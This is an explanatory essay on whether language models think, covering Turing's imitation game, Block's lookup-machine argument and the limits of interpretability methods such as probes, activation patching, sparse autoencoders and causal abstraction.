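# Combining Internal and Behavioral Evidence About Whether Language Models Think

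## What does behavior leave open about whether a machine thinks?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text. They hold conversations, write software and prove theorems. Many users attribute thought to them, saying that a model understands a question, reasons about it, believes its answer or intends to help. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such claims are literally true of any existing model and about what sort of evidence could settle this.

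Behavioral evidence is what a system does or says in response to inputs. Internal evidence is what researchers find about how the system represents and processes information between input and output. Much of it comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal parts and operations that cause a neural network's behavior. In this debate, thinking covers understanding, reasoning, belief and intention. Whether a model feels anything is a different question.

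Even if a machine behaves intelligently, the classic argument for seeking internal evidence is that two machines could behave exactly alike although only one of them thinks. This argument began as a reply to the British mathematician Alan Turing.

### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game. He thought that trying to answer the original question by studying the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would end in something like an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version that later became standard, the interrogator talks to one person and one machine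 and has to pick out the person.

Typing keeps voice and appearance out of the contest and still allows almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, which the respondent declines, and a chess problem. There is also a sum, 34957 plus 70764, which the respondent answers after thirty seconds with 105621. (The correct total is 105721. A machine that added quickly and never slipped would be easy to spot.)

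Turing saw that a machine might think, but so differently from a human that it would lose the imitation game. He called this objection very strong, but said it need not trouble anyone if some machine can play the game well. On his view, then, passing counts as evidence that a machine thinks, even though failing is little evidence that it doesn't. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning.

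In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) analyzed 1,023 games in which an interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then judged which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, interrogators took it for the human 73 percent of the time. Without the persona, the figure was 36 percent. For ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that runs on simple rules, the figure was 23 percent.

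GPT-4.5's score doubled when it was given instructions about manner, but being asked to use slang presumably doesn't make a model start to think. A defender of Turing can fairly answer that failing the test was never supposed to show an absence of thought. However, the participants' own accounts also suggest that they were mostly judging something other than thought. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 percent. The reasons they gave for their judgments most often concerned linguistic style, such as a typo. Jones and Bergen say the test fundamentally measures substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing.

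### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues that no behavioral test, however good, is enough to show that a machine thinks. He also shared the worry that human judges are too easily fooled. It would be strange if whether a machine thinks depended on how gullible people are. Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA out of a few keyword tricks, and his secretary still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

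So Block removed the judge and gave the behavioral view the best formulation he could find. In this version, a system is intelligent, in the sense of possessing thought or reason, if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. A paralyzed person, or a clever one who plays dumb, is not a counterexample, because each has the capacity without exercising it. Block even granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could define "sensible" without presupposing intelligence.

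Block then described his machine. English has a finite number of words, so a typist could type only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour. A large, well-funded team goes through all of these strings and keeps every one that reads as a conversation in which at least one party talks sense. To make the replies convincing, the team might imagine a specific character, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha. The machine stores the strings they keep. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine picks a string that begins with A, B, C and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up.

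The argument itself is short:

1. If the capacity to respond sensibly to any remarks is enough for intelligence, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The lookup machine has that capacity.
3. The lookup machine is not intelligent.
4. Therefore the capacity is not enough for intelligence.

The argument depends most on premise 3. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. He uses a chess example to answer the objection that he has merely changed the meaning of "intelligent". Jones plays two grandmasters at once, going second against one and first against the other, and relays each grandmaster's moves to the other. His moves are brilliant, but anyone who learns the method will stop crediting Jones with them, without changing what they mean by "intelligent".

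A more obvious complaint is that no such machine could exist. Block borrows an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes (arbitrarily, as he admits) that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might run to 100 sentences. The number of strings is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. At one atom per string, that is enough to store all the strings for a five-sentence conversation (10⁷⁵) but not for a six-sentence one (10⁹⁰). Block also describes a smaller design, a branching tree that stores one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. By the same arithmetic, a tree covering fifty remarks from the interrogator would still need around 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

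Block accepts the numbers but replies that his argument needs only logical possibility. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so one conceivable case that satisfies the definition without being intelligent refutes it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett urged him to amend the definition so that sensible responding counts as intelligence only when the system manages it without an exponential explosion of search. But this adds a condition on what happens inside the system, so anyone who accepts the amendment already agrees with Block that the inside matters.

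Block calls that conclusion psychologism, the doctrine that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the character of the information processing that produces it. Psychologism rules out at least one kind of process, but it does not require all intelligent beings to share the same kind. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. According to Block, the lookup machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which he admits he cannot define. Without a definition, his lesson is hard to apply to actual systems, since few of them will be as clear a case as a lookup table.

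Some philosophers reject Block's example. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its inner processes. If so, the example gives no reason to examine a machine's inner processes. But Block stipulates that the machine answers sensibly whatever the interrogator types, so the reply has to identify a flaw in the machine's behavior that is consistent with its always giving sensible answers.

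### How a language model produces text

The machines people have actually built work quite differently. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds them up, and passes a result to the next layer. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer recalculates that list in light of other tokens in the text. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy," the numbers for "it" start out generic, and over successive layers they come to reflect that "it" refers to the class.

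At the end the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

After "To be or not to", the token "be" should score high. The program appends a probable token and runs the network again on the longer text. In pretraining, an algorithm has the network predict the next token across a corpus that often runs to trillions of words, and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Developers then train the network further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, which turns a network that continues text into an assistant.

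Training a model to predict tokens does not show that it cannot reason. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model cannot reason because it only predicts tokens. This inference leaves out the later training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. In the case of Turing's sum, a network that reliably predicts what comes after "34957 + 70764 =" might have stored the answer or might add, and its training objective would be the same either way.

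### Rival explanations of the same output

A model would most resemble Block's machine if it produced an impressive answer by retrieval, meaning that the answer, or something close to it, was in the training text and the network stored it. Models do reproduce some passages word for word, and test questions do leak into training data. But Millière and Buckner cite research in which models produced text absent from their training corpus, and other work that found limits on how much a model can memorize.

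Millière and Buckner report that leading models have matched or exceeded human performance on benchmarks in advanced mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. Benchmark questions may have leaked into the training data, but an open mathematical problem has no finished proof to look up. A model that proves one cannot have simply retrieved the answer, but a correct proof does not show which process the model used to find it.

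A model could also produce right answers by using many shallow shortcuts, which rely on superficial patterns that happen to go along with those answers. Take the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet". A rule that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun gives "is", while a rule that finds the grammatical subject gives "are". If the sentence began "The keys to the cabinets", both rules would give "are", so a test made up of such sentences could not tell them apart. Careful experimenters therefore pick cases where the shortcut and the real rule give different answers, and models do well on such tests of grammar. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which models trained only on sentences with the subject and verb side by side still got the agreement right when many words came between the two.

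On other tasks, small changes of wording can make performance collapse, as one would expect if the model relied on shortcuts. But failure is ambiguous too. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that a child may fail a psychological test because she misunderstands the question, and a model may fail one because of the prompt's format. A skeptic can also always suggest a further, subtler shortcut. At some point, a rich enough set of shortcuts begins to look like a way of reasoning rather than an alternative to it, but behavioral tests do not show where that point lies.

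The remaining rival explanation is imitation. People who think wrote the training text, so a system that reproduces the patterns of their writing will produce text that looks like a thinker wrote it. Unlike a retriever, an imitator can write sentences that no one has written before, and its processing may be far from shallow. Block described an extreme case, a robot whose computer holds a complete theory of your psychology. When someone asks for your favorite philosopher, you think for a moment and say "Heraclitus". When the robot gets the same question, it calculates that you would make that noise and makes it. Block thought that the robot simulates your thinking without thinking your thoughts, though he conceded that he had only sketched the argument. The intuition that the machine doesn't think is much shakier here than it was for the toaster, because this robot's calculations follow every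 step of your reasoning and it is hard to say what they lack.

The imitation hypothesis probably threatens some attributions of thought more than others. A proof is valid whoever wrote it, so a system that imitates a mathematician well enough to settle an open conjecture must do whatever finding the proof takes, and calling this imitation explains rather little. But a system can produce the sentence "I believe this" just as easily without believing it. The three explanations can also apply to the same answer. For example, a model may retrieve a definition, apply a shortcut to it and phrase the result in the voice of a patient teacher.

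### The gaming problem

Imitation also makes behavior weaker evidence. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem, which they raised about feeling rather than thinking. Scientists infer that an animal feels pain from markers such as how it tends a wound. That inference is reasonable partly because an animal such as an octopus has had no access to human writing about which signs of pain people find convincing, whereas a language model's training text is full of it. Imitation can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that grimaces when a trainee doctor presses on it. The grimace is no evidence of pain, because the engineers programmed the robot to map pressure onto facial expressions.

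The same reasoning carries over to thought. Human text abounds in people who weigh options, admit mistakes, change their minds and announce what they intend to do. A system that learned to continue such text will show these markers of mind whatever its inner workings. In terms of probability, a marker supports an attribution of thought only to the extent that the ratio

P(marker | the system thinks) / P(marker | the system does not think)

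exceeds 1. If training makes the marker about equally likely either way, the ratio is close to 1, and observing the marker should hardly change anyone's mind.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess consciousness in AI, calls systems "anthropomimetic" if developers design and train them to reproduce the observable patterns of human conversation and cognition. It treats this imitation as an added difficulty in inferring what goes on in a mind from behavior. Behavior alone doesn't settle that question for animals either, but animals did not acquire their pain behavior by copying creatures in pain.

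The gaming problem takes away support for the claim that a model thinks without showing that the claim is false. A model could have learned to imitate thinkers from its training text and also think. The problem also affects some kinds of behavior more than others. A model can learn from its training text how mathematicians sound, but it cannot copy a proof that no one had yet found. The problem is most serious for a model's reports about itself.

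### Three levels of evidence

If behavior alone cannot separate the rival accounts, other kinds of evidence might. Van Duijn and colleagues sort the evidence into behavioral, representational and causal levels (they call the last "mechanistic") and illustrate the scheme with a test from developmental psychology. Maxi has chocolate in a blue cupboard, and it is moved to a green one while he is away. A child is asked where Maxi will look for it. A child who understands that Maxi has a false belief answers "blue".

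At the behavioral level, researchers ask the model the question and score its answer. This works with any system and lets them compare the model directly with people. But the answer "blue" might come from tracking what Maxi believes, from a copy of this well-known test in the training text, or from some surface cue. Variations on the story help rule out some of these explanations. For instance, if the cupboard doors are transparent, Maxi can see where the chocolate is, and the right answer changes.

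The representational level concerns what information a model's activations encode. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from the activations, to identify where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, as distinct from where it really is. Success suggests that the model encodes the distinction the test depends on. However, a powerful probe may learn to solve the task by itself, and the model may never use the information that a probe can extract.

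At the causal level, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes. If shifting the encoded belief from blue to green makes the model answer that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, the encoding very likely helps produce the answer.

Block's machine would pass the test about Maxi whether or not the doors were transparent. Anyone who opened it up would find stored conversations but no representation of Maxi's belief shared across them, and editing one stored reply would change only the conversations that use it. So the two further levels of evidence, representation and use, can reveal a difference that behavior doesn't, at least in this extreme case. Van Duijn and colleagues hold that a capability has a high degree of support when the behavior is robust and the model both represents the relevant variables and uses them. Whether such a capability should be called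 thinking depends on a theory of what thinking is, and probing a model does not provide that theory.

For most capacities that people attribute to language models, there is more behavioral evidence than internal evidence. Van Duijn and colleagues rate the behavioral evidence about tracking other people's beliefs as extensive, and the representational and causal evidence as sparse. Causal experiments require access to a model's weights, so most researchers run them on small models and narrow tasks. The companies that build the largest models can experiment on their own systems, but outsiders may be unable to replicate the results.

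## How do researchers look inside a language model, and how can they be misled?

Anyone who has a model's weights can measure everything that happens inside it exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares their position to that of a physicist who could measure and move every atom. But no one could tell from a list of several billion multiplications whether a model keeps track of where Maxi thinks his chocolate is. Researchers have to find larger parts and operations in the arithmetic, and every method for finding them can mislead.

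Most language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A block of neurons, called an MLP, then processes each token's numbers separately. Both parts add their results to a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer.

### Reading information with a probe

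Suppose researchers want to know whether a model encodes Maxi's belief. They run it on several thousand stories and save the activation h at one layer and one token. They label a story 1 if Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the blue cupboard and 0 if he thinks it is in the green one. A linear probe then estimates

P(blue | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The term w · h multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, b shifts the total, and σ converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the probe's w and b, not the model. If the probe then does well on new stories, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers have used such probes to read the state of an Othello board from a model trained on lists of moves.

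High accuracy can also reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model encodes. An activation may contain thousands of numbers, which makes it easier for a classifier to memorize labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this by assigning every word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, accuracy on this control task measures how much the probe can memorize. The probe's "selectivity" is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. By this standard, a probe that scored 97 percent on the real task and 92 percent on random labels would be less informative than one that scored 90 and 60.

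Another check is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that probes, and several more elaborate methods, can give plausible explanations of such networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard software reported brain regions that predicted the emotional content, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating each explanation of a network as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

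Even a probe that passes both checks may find information that the model never uses. Imagine an activation with just two numbers, h₁ and h₂, where the rest of the network depends only on

5h₁ + 0h₂.

If h₂ is 1 whenever Maxi thinks "blue" and 0 otherwise, a probe will read his belief perfectly from h₂, even though no change to h₂ could alter the model's answer.

This happens in trained models too. Ravichander and colleagues (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that models encode linguistic properties their task does not require. Much of this information was already in the numbers that stood for individual words at the input before the model learned the task. In synthetic tests, probes could read a property well above chance even when it varied at random and so could not help with the task. A network has no particular reason to erase all the information in a text that it doesn't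 need. So Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, treat information as only one condition for saying that an activation represents something. The model must also use the information, and the activation must be able to misrepresent.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

Researchers change a model's activations to learn what it uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the standard intervention, activation patching, with landmarks. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one part, such as an MLP layer. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that part's activation with the saved one. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the part probably helps to recall where landmarks are.

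A whole layer holds many kinds of information, so researchers often swap the activation along a single direction and leave the rest alone. Let a be the activation on the Eiffel Tower prompt, b the activation on the Colosseum prompt, and v a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

b_patched = b + (v · a − v · b) v.

Here v · a and v · b measure how far each activation extends along v, so the formula replaces the Colosseum's value along v with the Eiffel Tower's.

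Suppose the layer has only two neurons, with a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0), and the experimenter picks v = (1, 0). Then v · a = 1 and v · b = −1, so

b_patched = (−1, 0) + 2(1, 0) = (1, 0),

which is the same as a. If later layers rely on the first number to choose between the cities, the model will answer "Paris", and the experimenter will correctly conclude that v carries the relevant information.

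Now suppose instead that later layers do not depend on the first number at all. They push the answer toward "Paris" only if the second number is well above zero, and the information that normally settles the answer travels through some other part of the model. Swapping the whole activation now does nothing, because the second number is 0 for both prompts. But consider the diagonal direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2). This time v · a = 1/√2 and v · b = −1/√2, a difference of √2, and

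b_patched = (−1, 0) + √2(1/√2, 1/√2) = (0, 1).

The second number is now 1, so the model answers "Paris". The swap succeeds even though this layer does not contribute to the model's ordinary answer to either prompt.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The diagonal direction combines a "causally disconnected" direction, which differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, with a "dormant" one, which could affect the output but normally stays the same. They found such a direction in a real language model completing sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Anna". Earlier research had concluded that one MLP layer contributed almost nothing to this task. But when Makelov and colleagues used an algorithm to search that layer for a direction that would change the answer when swapped, they found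 one that seemed to encode the positions of the names.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, points out that swapping along the illusory direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, while swapping the entire layer increased it by 8 percent. If the layer supplied the information, it would be odd for swapping a small piece of it to reduce the preference so much when swapping the whole layer did not reduce it at all.

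One could reply that the layer does encode the names' positions, but in two directions whose effects normally cancel, and that swapping only one direction stops them from canceling. Makelov and colleagues grant that this is mathematically equivalent to their own description. But they think it unlikely that models generally work this way, because they argue that almost every MLP layer between two parts that share a feature would then have to contain such a canceling pair. Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can be meaningful, so researchers don't agree that every such direction is an artifact.

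Swapping is still useful despite the illusion. On the same task, Makelov and colleagues found a different direction that seems to encode the names' positions, and they supported it with further experiments on how the model produces and uses it. They consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to the illusion than swaps inside an MLP layer. It also helps to compare the effect of swapping a direction with the effect of swapping everything at that site, but this comparison isn't decisive. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that even the direction Makelov and colleagues validated had a larger effect than the full swap.

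Failed swaps can also mislead. Researchers have found backup parts that do little until the part they back up is disabled, so an important part may seem unnecessary when an experimenter removes it. A successful edit, meanwhile, does not show where a model stores a fact. Other researchers had been surprised to find that they could change a model's answer about a fact by editing layers where the fact did not appear to be stored. Makelov and colleagues explain this by showing that such an edit can work through a dormant pathway too. If an edit makes a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, researchers need further evidence to show that it changed something the model already used to represent the tower's location.

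### Sparse features and the replacement model

In the methods described so far, researchers had to decide in advance what to look for. A probe for Maxi's belief won't reveal a concept that nobody thought to label. Researchers could instead examine neurons one at a time, but in early studies many neurons responded to apparently unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction almost perpendicular to the others.

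Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover those directions. A researcher trains a second, smaller network to rebuild an activation h as a sum,

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each dᵢ is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. The number of features, n, can be in the millions, but training penalizes the autoencoder for using many at once, so only a few are active on each token. People or other models then use the texts that activate a feature most strongly to give it a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

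The number of features researchers find depends partly on their choices. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several finer ones, which is called feature splitting. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that this is a problem only for someone who expects a network to have one true decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the real level. Similarly, a coarse set of features might be best for controlling a model's output, and a fine set for explaining how it generalizes. This argument seems right when the sets differ only in level of detail. It would be less reassuring if two sets at the same level of detail gave different explanations of how the model reached an answer.

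Autoencoders also lose information. Bushnaq (2024) estimated how much in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of online notes. When the output of the best autoencoders of the time replaced a model's activations at one layer, the model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He argued that many papers had made the loss look small by reporting it on a linear scale, even though the last small improvements in prediction take the most computing power. The information an autoencoder leaves out might be noise, but it might also contain many of the model's rarer abilities.

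Attribution graphs trace how features activate one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained sparse features to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Substituting these features for the MLP blocks gives a replacement model, whose parts are easier to label than the original model's neurons.

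To study one prompt, the researchers run the original model and record its attention patterns, meaning which tokens it copied information from. They hold these patterns fixed in the replacement model and add a correction at each layer for whatever the features got wrong. With attention fixed, a feature's contribution to a later feature's input is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. For example, a feature with activation 2 and a connection weight of 1.5 contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. The graph shows the features as points and these contributions as arrows, and the researchers prune the ones that matter least to the answer.

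The method doesn't explain why attention moved information where it did, because it takes the attention patterns as given. The corrections guarantee that the replacement model agrees with the original on the prompt in question, but nobody knows what they contain. Without them, the replacement model for a small research network chose the same next token as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. Anthropic's researchers said that their graphs for Claude gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

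The researchers trained the features to reproduce each MLP block's output, but different steps can lead to the same output, so even a perfect match would leave some doubt about whether the features follow the model's own steps. Behavioral evidence has the same limitation for the model as a whole. An attribution graph is therefore best understood as a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by suppressing or strengthening a feature in that model and checking whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. A graph that passes this test provides much stronger evidence than an untested one.

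### Testing for a particular algorithm

These methods yield parts of an explanation. Researchers use causal abstraction to test a complete one, by checking whether a network carries out a stated algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations that give the same outputs as the model from those that also match its internal steps. Causal abstraction is meant to identify the second kind.

A network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, might first compute s = x + y and then s + z, or it might first compute t = y + z and then x + t. Both algorithms always give the same answer, so behavior cannot distinguish them. Researchers can test for the difference by swapping activations between runs on two inputs, such as (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 7). If the network computes s, some part of it should store s. Putting that part's activation from the second run into the first should replace 1 + 2 with 4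 + 5, and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. If it computes t instead, the corresponding swap should give 1 + 12 = 13.

Researchers make many such swaps and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy,

IIA = (swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's) / (all swaps).

A score of 1 means that the network and the algorithm responded the same way to every swap. To run the test, a researcher needs a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Searching every possible mapping would take far too long, so a method called Distributed Alignment Search adjusts the mapping step by step to raise the score. It can find variables spread over many neurons. This method also found the illusory direction in the experiment by Makelov and colleagues.

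If a network passed this test for one algorithm and failed it for all the others, we would have good reason to say that it carries out that algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether this happens in a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

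The researchers first searched every possible subset of neurons for candidate algorithms. They tried only two and found perfect implementations of both, each in several places. They then started from the circuits instead, listing every smaller circuit inside the network. Many of these computed XOR perfectly on their own, and for any one circuit there were several consistent ways to assign logical operations to its neurons. So neither the algorithm nor its location was unique, even though the explanations scored perfectly by the field's own standards.

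XOR has only four possible inputs, so it may be unusually easy to find several explanations that fit. A language model has vastly more inputs that researchers can use to rule explanations out, but it also has far more parts in which to find them. Méloux and colleagues listed all the candidates for a tiny model, which nobody can do for a large one. Different levels of description don't account for the conflict they found, because they deliberately compared explanations with the same aim and the same kind of simplification, and these still disagreed about the steps between input and output.

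Méloux and colleagues do not conclude that the explanations are worthless. A researcher who wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that lets them do so reliably. But someone who wants to know whether a model reached its answer by a particular line of reasoning needs more, since a rival explanation that omits the crucial step might score equally well. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for those who think an explanation should be unique, and also mention combining several independent explanations.

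### Rocks, networks and flexible mappings

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raised a more general worry in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Distributed Alignment Search usually considers only linear mappings, which combine activations by weighted sums, but a network may not store everything in a linear form. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm.

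To see why, suppose that each input produces a different pattern of activation. A flexible enough mapping can then identify the input from the pattern, compute the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input, and output that value. It can also run in reverse, converting a swapped value into activations that will produce the right output. The network only needs to have different activations for different inputs and be able to produce the outputs. The mapping can do the rest of the computation, much as Block's lookup machine could hold a conversation because its builders had already worked out the replies.

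Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They trained flexible mappings on language models with random weights, using a version of the task with Anna and Tom. The mappings reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent, even though the models had learned nothing and could not do the task. Like the dead salmon result, this was a false positive, but it came from a causal test.

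Hilary Putnam made a similar argument in *Representation and Reality* (1988), claiming that every ordinary physical object, including a rock, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a simple abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. For example, one might go through the states A, B, A, B, A, B, A in seven minutes. A rock's exact physical condition changes from minute to minute and never quite repeats, so we can label its conditions over those seven minutes s₁ to s₇. If we define A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through the same sequence of states as the automaton. If Putnam is right, and thinking is just a matter of implementing the right program, then every rock thinks.

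David Chalmers answered Putnam in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). He argued that a system that goes through the right states on one occasion implements a computation only if it would also have moved to the right next state from a different state or after a different input. Putnam's definitions lack this requirement, but Chalmers noticed that it is too weak on its own, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached could still satisfy it for simple automata. So he added a condition about structure. When a computation has several variables, the state of each must correspond to the state of a distinct part of the physical system, and these parts must affect one another as the computation requires.

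The appeal to what would have happened is enough to dismiss Putnam's original rock, but not the result about neural networks. Interchange interventions already test what happens when a variable takes a different value, and the flexible mappings passed those tests. The condition about structure is a stronger objection, because a mapping that mixes thousands of neurons in a complicated way to produce each variable doesn't pick out a distinct part of the network in any ordinary sense.

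The most natural reply is to restrict the mapping, for example by requiring it to be linear, or at least much simpler than the algorithm it is supposed to reveal. It should also work on new kinds of input that played no role in finding it, and the same search should fail on an untrained network. A network can fail the test under these rules, so the test is no longer trivial. However, some networks may encode a variable nonlinearly, and a linear search would miss it. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without some assumption about how models encode information. A finding that a network implements an algorithm is therefore only as good as the reasons for restricting the mapping, and those reasons have to come from outside the test.

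### How much of a large model do researchers understand?

These methods have worked far better on small networks and narrow tasks than on whole language models. In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that such reverse-engineering rests on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms successful networks learn.

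One influential reason for doubt was that individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata, a researcher who had helped to establish that view, publicly gave it up in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long informal essay for the AI company Goodfire, he argues that he and others misread the early evidence for superposition, and that the image model with the neuron for cats and cars was hard to interpret mainly because of flaws in its design. After he made ordinary improvements to the design, between 99 and 100 percent of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret.

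Cammarata makes a similar case for language models. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model, roughly 90 percent of the poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

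Cammarata thinks much of what looks like a jumble comes from neurons that gradually extend an original job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy" and finally responded to "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many of the weak activations one examines. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. The 90 percent figure is a rough estimate, and a stricter definition of "one job" would lower it.

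Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more precise tests on a related model, which sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. That accuracy is impressive, but the model only had to tell activating passages from random text, which is fairly easy for a neuron about, say, Colorado.

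Other work supports part of the claim. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to the output. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. One neuron contributes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron did not mention "John", so a label based only on what activates a neuron can miss what it does.

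Even if a model's neurons are clean, the rest of the network could still be hard to read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained model has much more need to compress information in the residual stream than in its neurons. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons while superposition remained common in the residual stream, where researchers often run their probes and swaps.

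The number of neurons is another obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active on each token to stay within Goodfire's 2.9 percent limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the count rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. Even with an accurate one-line description of each of those neurons, explaining how the largest model chose a single token would take about 286,000 lines.

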